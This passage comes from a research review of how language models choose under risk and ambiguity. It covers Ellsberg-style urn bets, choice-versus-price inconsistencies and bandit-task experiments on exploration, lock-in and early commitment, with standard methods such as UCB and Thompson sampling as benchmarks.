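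In another condition, the models saw 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble instead of its odds. This is closer to ambiguity, because the chooser has to estimate the odds from limited evidence. The commercial reasoning models changed only moderately, while the conversational ones chose the gamble with the highest average payoff much less consistently. The decisiveness of the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 1,000 to 7 for gains, so mathematical training did not make its choices reliable when it had to infer the odds. The later training stages also mattered more here. The reasoning version of Olmo-3-7B had a decisiveness of 22 for gains after supervised fine-tuning and 1,000 after training on pairs of answers. This weakens the suggestion that supervised fine-tuning explains the difference.

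This condition does not measure ambiguity aversion, because it presented both gambles as payoff histories, without stated odds. A chooser with a single prior would also be less certain which gamble is better after seeing 20 payoffs than after seeing 100. Testing for ambiguity aversion would require a choice between a gamble with a payoff history and one with stated odds.

Post-training can also change how much risk a model takes. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) compared a base model with versions fine-tuned to be harmless, helpful and honest. Fine-tuning on all three made the model choose more cautious investments, especially during recessions, and explicit instructions to adopt a particular attitude to risk did not easily override this caution. These results are compatible with those of Ge and colleagues, who found no systematic effect from the later stages of training. Their study mainly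 measured how consistently models chose the higher average payoff, and a model can become more cautious without becoming less consistent.

Caution learned this way might extend to unknown odds. A model that has learned to prefer the safe answer could treat "unknown" as a warning and choose the known urn for both colours without having any set of probabilities. To test this, researchers could give a model the same urn bets before and after post-training, with prizes on both colours. The base model would first have to pass a control with known odds, because models without post-training mostly ignored the stated odds in Gupta and colleagues' coin tests.

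*Sparks of Rationality* makes a related comparison on ambiguity between two versions of Olmo-3-7B, but both had been through post-training. The conversational version's choices followed the order of the options, so its results do not show whether conversational training changes attitudes to unknown odds.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

A model's attitude to unknown odds should stay the same however the question is asked. Current models fail a simple version of this requirement even when the odds are known. A preregistered experiment from May 2026, whose write-up is still a draft, put 25,920 separate questions about pairs of gambles to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. Each pair had a safer gamble with a modest prize and a riskier one with a larger prize. For example, an 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $40 are both worth $8 on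 average. In separate conversations, the model chose between the two gambles and named a selling price for each.

The models often chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. People did the same in experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in the early 1970s. The table shows the four models' average results at their lowest and highest reasoning settings.

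| Measure | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and price disagree | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chooses safer gamble, prices riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chooses riskier gamble, prices safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Smallest disagreement that noise cannot explain away | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The last row helps separate systematic inconsistency from chance, since a model that answered both questions by coin toss would also disagree with itself half the time. Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble in 80% of conversations and gives it the higher price in 35%. However the answers are paired, at least 45% of the pairs must disagree. For coin tosses this minimum would be zero, so most of the inconsistency was systematic. Reasoning reduced the inconsistency, but much of it remained. The models rarely made mistakes on control questions where one gamble was simply better,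 so they understood the task.

No rule for choosing under ambiguity explains this. Subjective expected utility, maxmin, the alpha-weighted rule and the smooth model all assign each option one value, so the option chosen should also get the higher price. A credal set doesn't help, because the odds were stated and the set would have only one member. One possible explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while pricing draws attention to the size of the prize.

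If that explanation is right, it affects how researchers should test ambiguity aversion. The urns in Ellsberg's problem pay the same prize, so a model might price them almost equally and still choose the known urn every time. Language models' prices can also be inconsistent. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B would sell everyday items for an average of $5.17 but pay $7.89 for them, so someone could buy the items from it and sell them straight back at a profit.

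### A preference of the model or of the role

A sentence in the prompt can change a model's attitude to risk, and sometimes its choice between urns. Adding Nobandegani and colleagues' invariance principle to the prompt reversed one of GPT-4's choices, but Bini and colleagues' instruction to act as a rational investor had only a small effect. It is therefore unclear whether the attitude belongs to the model or to the role the prompt gives it.

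The transcripts in *Sparks of Rationality* support the second answer. When a prompt asks for fear, Qwen3-8B first notes that the user wants it to pretend, then works out what a frightened person would do and chooses that. Its ordinary answers can look like a role as well. When it had to choose between $20 and $30 without any emotional prompt, it reasoned in part that an AI has no personal preferences and so perhaps ought to answer "Indifferent". On this view, the model takes the known urn because an assistant asked for a sensible choice would do so, and it would choose differently if it were playing a different character.

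One argument for the first answer is that people's choices also shift with mood and wording, yet economists still credit them with preferences as long as the shifts follow some regular pattern. Most models in *Sparks of Rationality* avoided the unknown urn across different prizes and wordings without being told to be cautious. Injected sadness changed the choice although the prompt assigned no role, so the attitude depends at least partly on the model's internal state. The caution that *AI as Decision-Maker* traced to fine-tuning also persisted when models were instructed to behave differently.

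When a prompt gives the model an emotion or personality, the role better explains its choices, because the model's own reasoning refers to it. The default choice of the known urn is harder to explain. Training may have given the model a lasting attitude to ambiguity, or a lasting character whose attitude it reports. These two possibilities would look the same until a prompt replaced the character.

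An experimenter could learn more by offering bets on both colours under many roles, including some unrelated to risk, such as a translator or a geography teacher. If a fearful character avoids red from the unknown urn but accepts black, the prompt has changed the model's beliefs. If the character avoids both, the prompt has changed the model's attitude to ambiguity or its idea of what a fearful person would say. If the index of ambiguity aversion, b, stays near 0.2 under every unrelated role, it makes sense to attribute the attitude to the model. If b jumps between 0 and 0.4, it would describe only the combination of model and prompt.

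## Language-model agents facing unknown options in bandit tasks

In Ellsberg's problem, a person chooses between known and unknown odds without being able to learn more first. In a bandit task, an agent chooses repeatedly among options, called arms, and can learn their average payoffs only by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. For example, a website faces a bandit task when it picks one of five advertisements for each visitor, because it gets data only on the advertisements it shows.

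An agent explores when it chooses an option to learn about it, and exploits when it chooses the one that looks best so far. If it explores too little, it may never find the best option, and if it explores too much, it wastes rounds on poor ones.

### Regret and the standard methods

In the simplest version, arm a pays 1 with a fixed probability μ(a) and 0 otherwise, and the agent plays T rounds. Its regret is the expected reward it gives up by not always choosing the best arm:

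regret = T · μ* − Σ μ(a_t),

where μ* is the highest of the probabilities, a_t is the arm that the agent chooses in round t, and the sum runs over all rounds. If the best arm pays 60% of the time and the others pay 40%, each choice of another arm adds 0.2 to the regret. An agent that settles on a poor arm has regret that grows in proportion to T. Under a good method, regret is sublinear, which means that the average loss per round falls towards zero.

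The greedy rule tries each arm once and then always takes the arm with the highest average reward. Suppose there are five arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0, and the chance of a 1 is 60% for one arm and 40% for the other four. If the best arm gives 0 on its first trial and at least one other arm gives 1, the rule never returns to the best arm, because its average stays at 0 while the other arm's stays above 0. The probability of this is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 35%.

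Two standard methods avoid the problem, and researchers use them as yardsticks for language models.

- Upper confidence bounds (UCB) add a bonus to each arm's average reward and choose the arm with the highest total:

  index(a) = average reward of a + √(C / n(a)).

Here n(a) is the number of times the agent has tried the arm, so the bonus shrinks with each try. In theory C grows with the logarithm of T, but experimenters often set it to 1.
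- Thompson sampling starts from a prior, usually uniform, over each arm's chance of giving a reward. In every round it updates the prior by Bayes' rule, draws one value for each arm from the posterior, and chooses the arm with the highest draw.

Suppose arm A has paid 10 times in 16 tries and arm B twice in 4 tries. The greedy rule picks A. UCB gives A an index of 0.625 + 0.25 = 0.875 and B an index of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so it picks B. Thompson sampling picks B about 32% of the time.

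UCB behaves much like a chooser who values each arm by the best case in a range that narrows with evidence, whereas maxmin uses the worst case. But, as with the split ensemble, a chooser with a single prior can also have reason to try the less certain option first. Suppose she believes that an unknown arm is equally likely to win 90% or 10% of the time, and that a known arm wins 50% of the time. Playing the known arm for two rounds gives 1 expected win. If she tries the unknown arm first, she wins half the time, and after a win its probability of winning again is 0.82, so she stays with it. After a loss she switches to the known arm. This plan gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.16 expected wins.

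An agent that avoids untried options may dislike ambiguity, but it may also have a single pessimistic prior or, like the greedy rule, ignore the value of information. The experiments below mostly measure how much language models explore and do not distinguish between these explanations.

### GPT-4 and five buttons

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, an experiment that shaped later work. In each round, the model received a description of the task and the history so far, and chose an arm. The main problem lasted 100 rounds and had five arms, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. An easier problem had four arms, with reward rates of 75% for one and 25% for each of the others.

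Five two-way choices gave 32 prompt designs.

- The arms were buttons to press or advertisements to show.
- The instructions were neutral or hinted at the need to balance exploration and exploitation.
- The history listed every round, or gave only the number of tries and average reward for each arm.
- The model named one arm, or gave a probability for each arm, from which a program then drew.
- The model answered directly, or reasoned step by step first.

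They also varied the temperature between 0 and 1. GPT-4 was expensive, so they ran it on only ten set-ups, with ten runs of each on the main problem.

Rewards vary so much by chance that ten runs can't separate a good method from a bad one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore looked for two patterns that predict poor results in the long run. In a suffix failure, after some round, the agent never chooses the best arm again. They report the share of runs in which the agent never chooses the best arm in the second half. In a uniform-like failure, the agent keeps choosing all arms about equally often. They measure this by multiplying the least-chosen arm's share of rounds by the number of arms, so 1 means a perfectly even spread.

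The table shows some results on the main problem. The reward is the median over runs, rescaled so that always choosing a poor arm gives 0 on average and always choosing the best arm gives 1.

| Chooser | Suffix failures | Evenness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Greedy rule | 48% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
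| GPT-4, basic prompt, temperature 1 | 40% | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with summarised history | 60% | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with probabilities as the answer | 0% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4, same prompt with a second reminder to reason | 0% | 0.33 | 0.47 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 chose the best arm almost every time in some runs and hardly ever in the others. Its median reward beat UCB's despite the failures because runs that settled on the best arm by luck lost no reward to exploration. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the task to 500 rounds, more than 60% of GPT-4's runs had suffix failures and its average reward fell well below that of the standard methods. Raising the temperature made the choices more random but did not fix the failures.

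When asked for probabilities, GPT-4 no longer abandoned the best arm, but it kept spreading its choices and never concentrated on the arms with higher rewards. This also lowered its reward over 200 rounds.

Only the set-up in the last row avoided both failures. It combined the button story, the hint, the summarised history, temperature 0 and step-by-step reasoning, with a reminder to reason at the end of each message. Without that reminder, GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning. Ten runs without a failure are weak evidence, since an agent that fails 20% of the time would get through ten runs without failing about one time in nine. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore repeated the set-up with 40 runs of 200 rounds and found a suffix failure rate of 3%, compared with 12% when they replaced the summary with the full list of rounds. The version with the summary still had a median reward of only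 0.54, against 0.65 with the full list and 0.70 for UCB, so its advantage is reliability over longer tasks.

GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4, and Llama 2 did much worse. On the easier problem, most GPT-4 set-ups avoided suffix failures even though they chose much as the greedy rule would, because a little exploration is enough when the gap between arms is wide.

### Reweighting the history

Some of GPT-4's failures came from how the prompt presented the evidence. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the strongest support for this. It measured regret against the best fixed choice in hindsight, in tasks where the losses could change arbitrarily from round to round. GPT-4 and several other models achieved sublinear regret in most of the main tests. In those tests, however, the model saw every option's loss after each round, so it had no need to explore.

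Park and colleagues' bandit tests, where the model saw only the result of its own choice, bear more directly on exploration. As Krishnamurthy and colleagues report, Park and colleagues later ran the five-arm problem for 100 rounds, prompting the model to reason step by step and give a probability for each arm. They also reweighted the history by dividing each loss by the probability with which the model had chosen that arm. If the model chose an arm with probability 0.1 and lost 1, the prompt listed a loss of 10 for that arm and 0 for the others. Averaged over many rounds, this gives 0.1 × 10 = 1, the true loss. The totals estimate the total loss from always choosing each arm.

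With this prompt, GPT-4 and GPT-4o earned high rewards and had neither kind of failure. Without the reweighting, GPT-4 spread its choices more evenly and GPT-4o had suffix failures. Asking for probabilities, as the 2024 prompts did, can therefore work, but the models needed a program to process the history for them.

The best way to present the history depends on the task. In one of Park and colleagues' tests, the losses of two options alternated for a while and then stayed fixed. GPT-4 did better than standard algorithms when it was given the full list of losses and much worse when it was given only the totals, which hide the pattern. They also found sequences on which GPT-4 seemed to have linear regret even with full information. In one, the option GPT-4 favoured in each round had a loss of 10 and the other had a loss of zero.

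The wording of the goal also affects how models explore. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) compared two instructions given to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5. One told the model to maximise reward by "pulling the arm" most likely to succeed, and the other by "finding out" which arm that was. Models often committed early to a poor arm under the first instruction but explored more efficiently under the second, with GPT-4 having the lowest regret. In two-armed problems, GPT-4 was competitive with UCB and Thompson sampling when the arms' chances of success differed by 0.4 or more, but struggled when they differed by 0.2.

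### High scores on forgiving tasks

Models released after GPT-4 can appear to explore very well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave a version of the Iowa Gambling Task to 120 people and five models (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1). The player repeatedly draws cards from four decks. Two decks pay more per card but lose money in the long run because of occasional large penalties, while the other two pay less per card but make money in the long run.

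All five language models chose the good decks more often than people did, and all except GPT-4o came close to the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. Li and colleagues reworded the task and changed the payoffs to reduce the chance that the models were repeating memorised answers. According to a learning model they fitted to the choices, the language models took the deck with the highest learned value more consistently than people did.

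The models clearly learned from the penalties, but a model loses nothing by settling on one of the two good decks and ignoring the other, because both have the same long-run value. In the last ten rounds, people drew about equally from both good decks, while each model leaned towards one.

In *Beyond Numeric Rewards*, Xia, Liu and colleagues tested language models on a task in which the agent picks two options per round and learns only which of them wins. The best models quickly included the strongest option in their pairs without special training, so they had low weak regret over short periods. Weak regret counts only the better option of each pair, so an agent can do well on it without ever settling on a single option.

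### Early lock-in with two peers

Success on easier tasks did not remove early commitment. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-4 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. A model had to pass arithmetic questions to either peer A, which answered correctly 60% of the time, or peer B, which answered correctly 50% of the time. In each round, the prompt showed the peers' past performance and how often the model had chosen each one. Each model completed 30 runs of 50 rounds.

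UCB mostly chose the better peer but still checked the other. All three language models again produced two groups of runs, one in which they chose A almost every time and one in which they almost never did. They settled on a choice within the first few rounds and rarely switched.

This test makes the failure look more serious than it is, because choosing the worse peer for all 50 rounds loses only 5 correct answers on average. An agent that picked one peer by coin toss and stayed with it would lose 2.5 on average, the same as one that alternated between them. Choi and colleagues therefore also varied A's success rate from 10% to 90%, with B fixed at 50%. Even with A at 10%, Qwen2.5-7B often gave A nearly all the questions, losing about 20 correct answers. Since the model kept choosing A against clear evidence, a bias towards that label may be part of the cause. GPT-5 explored more than the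 other two models in several settings but still often ended up choosing one peer almost exclusively.

In a direct test of lock-in, Qwen2.5-7B chose between two peers that were right 60% and 40% of the time. In half of the runs, it chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds, which is no better than picking a peer by coin toss at the start and keeping it. Giving the model upper confidence bound (UCB) scores from an external calculator removed the problem.

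*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) shows a similar reluctance to switch in DeepSeek, Gemini-2.5 and GPT-4.1. When both arms were equally good and the sampling settings allowed little randomness, the models changed arms after only 3%, 3% and 9% of losses. Staying with one arm doesn't lower expected reward when the arms are equal. When one arm was better, the same habit helped, and the models chose the better arm in 95% to 98% of rounds. Setting the temperature to 2 made Gemini-2.5 switch more, but it then chose the better arm in only 65% of rounds. Reluctance to switch lowers reward mainly when the first impression is wrong or the best option changes.

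### When the better option changes

*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tests how DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 respond when the best option changes. The models chose between two planets, E and V, and won or lost 100 coins on each choice. The chances of winning were 80% on E and 20% on V, or the reverse, or 50% on both. The prompt said that the better planet might change several times, but not when.

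The chances changed once the model had chosen the target planet in at least 7 of its last 10 choices, or after 16 rounds if it had not. They followed a fixed cycle in one condition and a random order in the other. Each model played 200 runs of 250 rounds in each condition. The table gives averages, with one set of human figures for reference. "Rounds on old option" is the number of rounds a player kept choosing the previously better planet after a reversal.

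| Player | Order of changes | Switches after a loss | Rounds on old option | Wins out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 131 |
| People | | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

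After a win, every model stayed with its choice more than 93% of the time. After a loss, the models switched much less often than people did, and DeepSeek-V3.2 almost never switched. Changing the planets' labels or their order in the prompt made little difference.

The two chances of winning always sum to 100%, so a player who tossed a coin in every round would win 125 times on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 won fewer rounds than that in both conditions, and GPT-5.2 won fewer in the fixed cycle. These low totals are partly due to the rule for changing the chances, which ends a favourable period soon after a player has found the better planet. The rule also limits the scores of people, who won only 12 more rounds than a player tossing a coin would on average.

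DeepSeek-V3.2's averages of 20 and 27 for staying on the old option can mislead. No period lasts longer than 16 rounds, so the count ran on into later periods, in some of which the old option was the better one again. The regret figures avoid this problem. Each wrong choice after a reversal costs 60 coins. In the fixed cycle, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 812 coins per reversal, which equals about 13.5 wrong choices in at most 16 rounds, compared with about 6 for people.

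How often people switch isn't a standard of rationality either. Suppose a player knows that one planet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, but not which is which. After one win on planet E, she gives E a probability of 0.8 of being the better planet. A loss on E cancels that win and takes her back to 0.5, so a single loss after several wins is no reason to leave. In the random condition, Gemini-3-Flash won almost exactly as often as people did while switching less than half as often after losses. Its rigidity was therefore a difference in style that did little harm in this task, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2's was a clear failure.

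### Gathering evidence without rewards

In an ordinary bandit task, an agent that explores gives up reward, so it is hard to tell whether it did poorly because it chose uninformative options or because it misread their results. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, using a task with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds without earning anything, then names the biased button. In some rounds, up to three buttons are unavailable.

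The best strategy is always to press the available button that is most likely to be the biased one. At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being biased. If the player presses A and it shows red, A's chance rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 37.5%, and she should press it again. If it shows green, A's chance drops to about 6%, and she should try another button. This strategy finds the biased button in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed the study found it in about 61%, and the best models roughly matched them.

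Guiomar and colleagues divided each player's shortfall from the best strategy into a loss from sampling and a loss from inference. They calculated how often a player would have succeeded with the presses it actually made and a perfect final judgement. The loss from sampling is the gap between the best strategy's success rate and this figure, and the loss from inference is the gap between this figure and the player's actual success rate. Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the loss from inference by 10.9 percentage points but the loss from sampling by only 3.0. Several reasoning models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model chose its presses worse than people did, and the difference was significant in all but one of the conditions tested.

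Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence, and its probability of pressing the biased button stayed near 25%, the rate for random presses. With extended reasoning, that probability rose to 61% by the end of the longest games. Button presses earned no reward in this task, so a dislike of betting on unknown odds can't explain the poor sampling, though it could still contribute to lock-in when choices earn rewards.

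### Failures in 2024 and 2026

Early commitment to one option still occurs in models tested in 2026. GPT-5 committed early even though its prompt contained the kind of summary that GPT-4 had needed in 2024 to avoid this, so a summary alone does not reliably prevent it. Some models are also still slow to leave an option after losses, severely so in the case of DeepSeek-V3.2 and mildly for Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2. Models also still choose less well what to sample, a weakness that extended reasoning reduced but did not remove.

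Other failures were mostly specific to the models or prompts of 2024. The successful GPT-4 set-up relied on a repeated reminder to reason, which reasoning models don't need. GPT-4 spread its choices evenly when it had to answer with probabilities, and Park and colleagues removed this behaviour by reweighting the history. Even spreading isn't the main failure reported in any of the later reward-based tests, although GPT-5 behaved similarly when it pressed buttons almost at random without extended reasoning.

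The 2026 results can't show how much the rate of early commitment has fallen, because none of these studies repeats the five-arm problem. GPT-5 had 50 rounds to choose between two options that differed by 0.1, while GPT-4 in 2024 had 100 or more rounds to choose among five that differed by 0.2. Developers have also released successors to GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 since these tests.

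## Why language-model agents stop exploring

A language-model agent might keep choosing one arm for at least four reasons. It may be averse to ambiguity and avoid other arms because their odds are unknown. It may have a pessimistic single prior and expect low rewards from them. It may be short-sighted and ignore what it could learn from other arms for later rounds. Or it may be overconfident and draw a firm conclusion from a few results. Of these, only ambiguity aversion could be a sign that the agent has a set of probabilities.

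### Two rounds with an unknown arm

Suppose an agent plays two rounds. Arm A is known to give a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so playing it twice yields 1.0 on average. Arm B also gives 1 or 0, but the probability of getting 1 is unknown. An agent with a uniform prior over that probability can reason as follows.

1. The first try of B is worth 0.5.
2. If B pays, its estimated chance rises to 2/3, and the agent plays it again.
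3. If B doesn't pay, the estimate falls to 1/3, and the agent switches to A, which is worth 0.5.
4. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.083, so it should try B first.

If the agent has a Beta prior with mean 0.2 and a weight of two imaginary tries, the first try of B is worth only 0.2. Even a win raises the estimate only to 0.47, so the agent would go back to A after either result. Trying B first is therefore worth 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, less than the 1 it expects from playing A twice, so it never tries B. A maxmin agent whose priors have the same weight and means from 0.2 to 0.8 also values trying B first at 0.7, because the lowest mean gives the worst case. The two agents make the same choices, although only the second has a set of priors.

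A short-sighted agent with the uniform prior sees a tie in the first round. If A pays 52% of the time, it plays A twice for 1.04, although trying B first is worth 1.093. *Why wait?* (2026) gives a general rule for a simpler case, in which a risky arm either always pays 1 or never does. Let ψ be the prior probability that the arm is good, F the average payoff of a safe arm, and γ the value of a reward next round relative to the same reward now. Trying the risky arm is worthwhile if

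F < ψ / (1 − γ + γψ).

With F = 0.5 and ψ = 0.3, an agent that cares only about the present (γ = 0) refuses, because the right-hand side is 0.3. An agent with γ = 0.9 accepts, because the right-hand side is 0.81. But it would also refuse if ψ were below about 0.09, so a refusal could come from short-sightedness or pessimism.

Overconfidence can stop the agent from returning to B after a failure, though not from trying it the first time. Suppose B has failed once and 20 rounds remain. With a uniform prior, the agent now estimates B's chance of success at 1/3, against 1/2 for A, so trying B again loses 0.17 on average. But there is a 1/6 chance that the next two tries both succeed, which would raise the estimate to 0.6 and give B an expected advantage of 0.1 over A in each of the last 18 rounds. The expected gain is 0.3, so the agent should try again. An agent that treats one failure as ten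 estimates B's chance at 1/12 and never tries it again.

More rounds also weaken the case for avoiding B. Over 100 rounds, even the pessimist with a mean of 0.2 should try it. The first try gives up 0.3 in expected reward, but the chance of two early wins adds about 0.9. The maxmin agent should do the same if it plans that far ahead. An agent would avoid B for 100 rounds only if it were much more pessimistic, had a wider set of priors, or ignored future rounds.

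Most bandit tests have no arm with known odds, but ambiguity aversion could still cause lock-in by favouring whichever arm the agent has tried more often. Suppose one arm has succeeded in 20 of 50 tries and a better arm has failed on its only try. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 gives them lower probabilities of success of 0.38 and 0. A maxmin agent that compares lower probabilities each round never switches to the better arm, and its record looks the same as an overconfident agent's.

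### Adding the opposite arm

A third arm can distinguish these explanations. Suppose arm C pays exactly when B does not. The pessimist expects B to pay 20% of the time, so it must expect C to pay 80% of the time, and it plays C. For the maxmin agent, C's chance of paying also ranges from 20% to 80%. The worst case is 20% for both B and C, so the maxmin agent stays with A.

This applies the two-colour urn test to a bandit task. An agent that avoids both B and C when A gives a reward 49% of the time can't be following a single prior, however pessimistic or short-sighted the agent is.

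The maxmin agent avoids both B and C only if it judges each choice separately. Playing B once and C once gives one expected win over two rounds, whatever the odds. Playing A twice gives the same at 50% and less at 49%. Tossing a coin between B and C gives the same protection in a single round. An experimenter should therefore offer one final choice and check whether the agent tries to randomise.

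### Evidence of short-sighted choice

*EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tasks for language-model agents, tested whether agents explore too little because they misunderstand the task. One version of the prompt stated that there were 100 periods. Another added that only the agent's best action would count, so trying other actions could not lower its score. The paper concludes that not knowing the number of periods can't be the only reason for low exploration in models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro. This counts against a simple misunderstanding, but a model can know how many periods remain and still ignore that when it chooses.

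The horizon task in *CogBench* (2024), a collection of psychology experiments adapted for language models, is better suited to that question. The agent first sees four results from two arms, sometimes three from one arm and one from the other. It then makes either one free choice or six. Information from a choice is useful only if more choices follow, so an agent that plans ahead should pick the less familiar arm more often when it has six choices than when it has one. A short-sighted agent would choose the same way in both cases.

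Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, looked for a cause inside the models. They used a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones, so a good choice opens up further combinations. They found that the models represent uncertainty and the choice in earlier layers, and the value of opening up options in later ones. They infer that the models decide before that value can affect the choice. This is consistent with short-sightedness, but the order of the layers alone doesn't prove that the later signal would have changed the choice.

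### Evidence about priors

In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) varied the names of the arms. Informative names made models explore less. The models' performance improved when the names matched the rewards and fell sharply when they did not. A single prior learned from text explains this well, since a name that sounds unrewarding lowers the arm's expected payoff. It can't explain why a model locks in to one of two buttons with neutral labels, unless the prior favors one of the labels.

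In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) divided Thompson sampling into three steps and gave each to a separate call to GPT-4o. One call updates a written description of what the agent knows, another uses that description to draw a plausible guess of each arm's payoff, and the third picks the arm with the highest guessed payoff. They controlled the prior directly by writing in the starting description that each arm had a uniform prior.

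The test used the five-armed problem where GPT-4 had often got stuck on one arm. The call that updated the counts kept them correct, and the call that chose an arm usually picked the one with the highest guess. But even at a temperature of 1, the call that drew the guesses favoured the arm with the most successes so far in many runs, so the agent behaved much like the greedy rule. At a temperature of 1.2, the agent's regret over 100 rounds was lower than that of ordinary Thompson sampling, though this compares 20 runs of the agent with 1,000 of Thompson sampling.

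A pessimistic prior can't explain the greedy runs, because the prompt supplied an even prior and the agent updated it correctly. The agent's guesses varied too little for the amount of evidence, which is a form of overconfidence. This result applies to an agent given explicit instructions for each step, and a model choosing by itself may fail for other reasons.

In a second task, the agent had 20 turns to solve a customer's technical problem. GPT-4o wrote its own prior, a list of possible causes with probabilities, and sometimes left out the true one. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the list included the true cause but still let GPT-4o assign its probability, the agent did far better than the other designs they tested. A poor single prior was therefore a cause of failure in this open-ended task.

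### Beliefs that move slowly and choices that do not

Overconfidence could mean that beliefs change too much after a few results, or that choices follow small differences in belief too strictly. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* fitted a learning rule to choices between two equally good arms. After each result, the rule moves the chosen arm's value a fraction of the way towards the reward, and this fraction is called the learning rate. A second parameter, the inverse temperature, sets how strictly choices follow the values.

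The fitted learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22, and the inverse temperature was 5, the highest value the researchers allowed. So according to the fit, the models learn slowly from each result but act firmly on what they have learned. The models also almost always started with the same arm, and an early win there could lead them to keep choosing it for the whole run.

The fit doesn't fully explain the behaviour. If a win counts as 1, the value of an arm that wins 25% of the time settles near 0.25. With an inverse temperature of 5, the rule then picks that arm over an untried one about 78% of the time. At the strictest sampling settings, the models stayed with their arm more often than that, even after losses. A habit of repeating the last choice could explain the difference without any belief about the arms. The paper suggests adding such a habit to the fitted model.

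*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) also found a gap between reasoning and choice. Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, had to calculate UCB scores before choosing, and its calculations were correct in 87% of cases. Even when they were correct, it chose the greedy arm 58% of the time and the optimal arm 21% of the time. The optimal arm has the highest score overall and the greedy arm has the highest score among those already tried, so the two differ only when an untried arm scores best. When the model chose the greedy arm, it had therefore correctly calculated that an untried arm scored higher.

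Ambiguity aversion would produce this pattern, but so would frequency bias, the tendency to repeat the action that appears most often in the prompt. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a study of biochemical design tasks, suggests that the history of past choices contributes to the pattern. The strength of the intention to explore that a reasoning model expressed in its written reasoning had almost no relation to how new its choices were. A tool that supplied uncertainty estimates closed roughly half the gap between the model and statistical methods that use uncertainty. Also removing the history from the prompt made the model seek uncertain options about as much as Thompson sampling does. An agent that simply disliked unknown odds should still avoid uncertain options when it can't see its past choices.

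### Steering the activations

An earlier experiment changed how much a model explored without changing the evidence it saw. In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) had Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, choose repeatedly between two buttons whose rewards had a standard deviation of 10. The model wrote a short thought before each choice. It soon settled on one button, even when both averaged 100. That loses no reward, but the model also often settled on the worse button when the averages were 99 and 101. After ten tries of each button, the difference between the observed averages would still have a standard error of about 4.5, more than twice the true difference.

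Raising the temperature barely changed this, even at settings where the model stopped producing valid answers. Rahn and colleagues therefore built a steering vector in three steps.

1. For each recorded round t, sample 25 replies and calculate the entropy h of the resulting choices. It is high when the model is undecided.
2. Take the model's activations z just before it replies, and subtract their average over the run.
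3. Average these differences, weighted by entropy:

u = (1/Z) Σ h_t · (z_t − z̄),

where z̄ is the run's average and Z is the sum of the weights.

Adding the vector u to the activations while the model wrote made it switch buttons more and use words such as "variance" and "uncertainty" more often in its reasoning. A vector with the same numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so u's direction mattered. The vector u also worked when slot machines replaced the buttons, and the method worked on a second model, DBRX.

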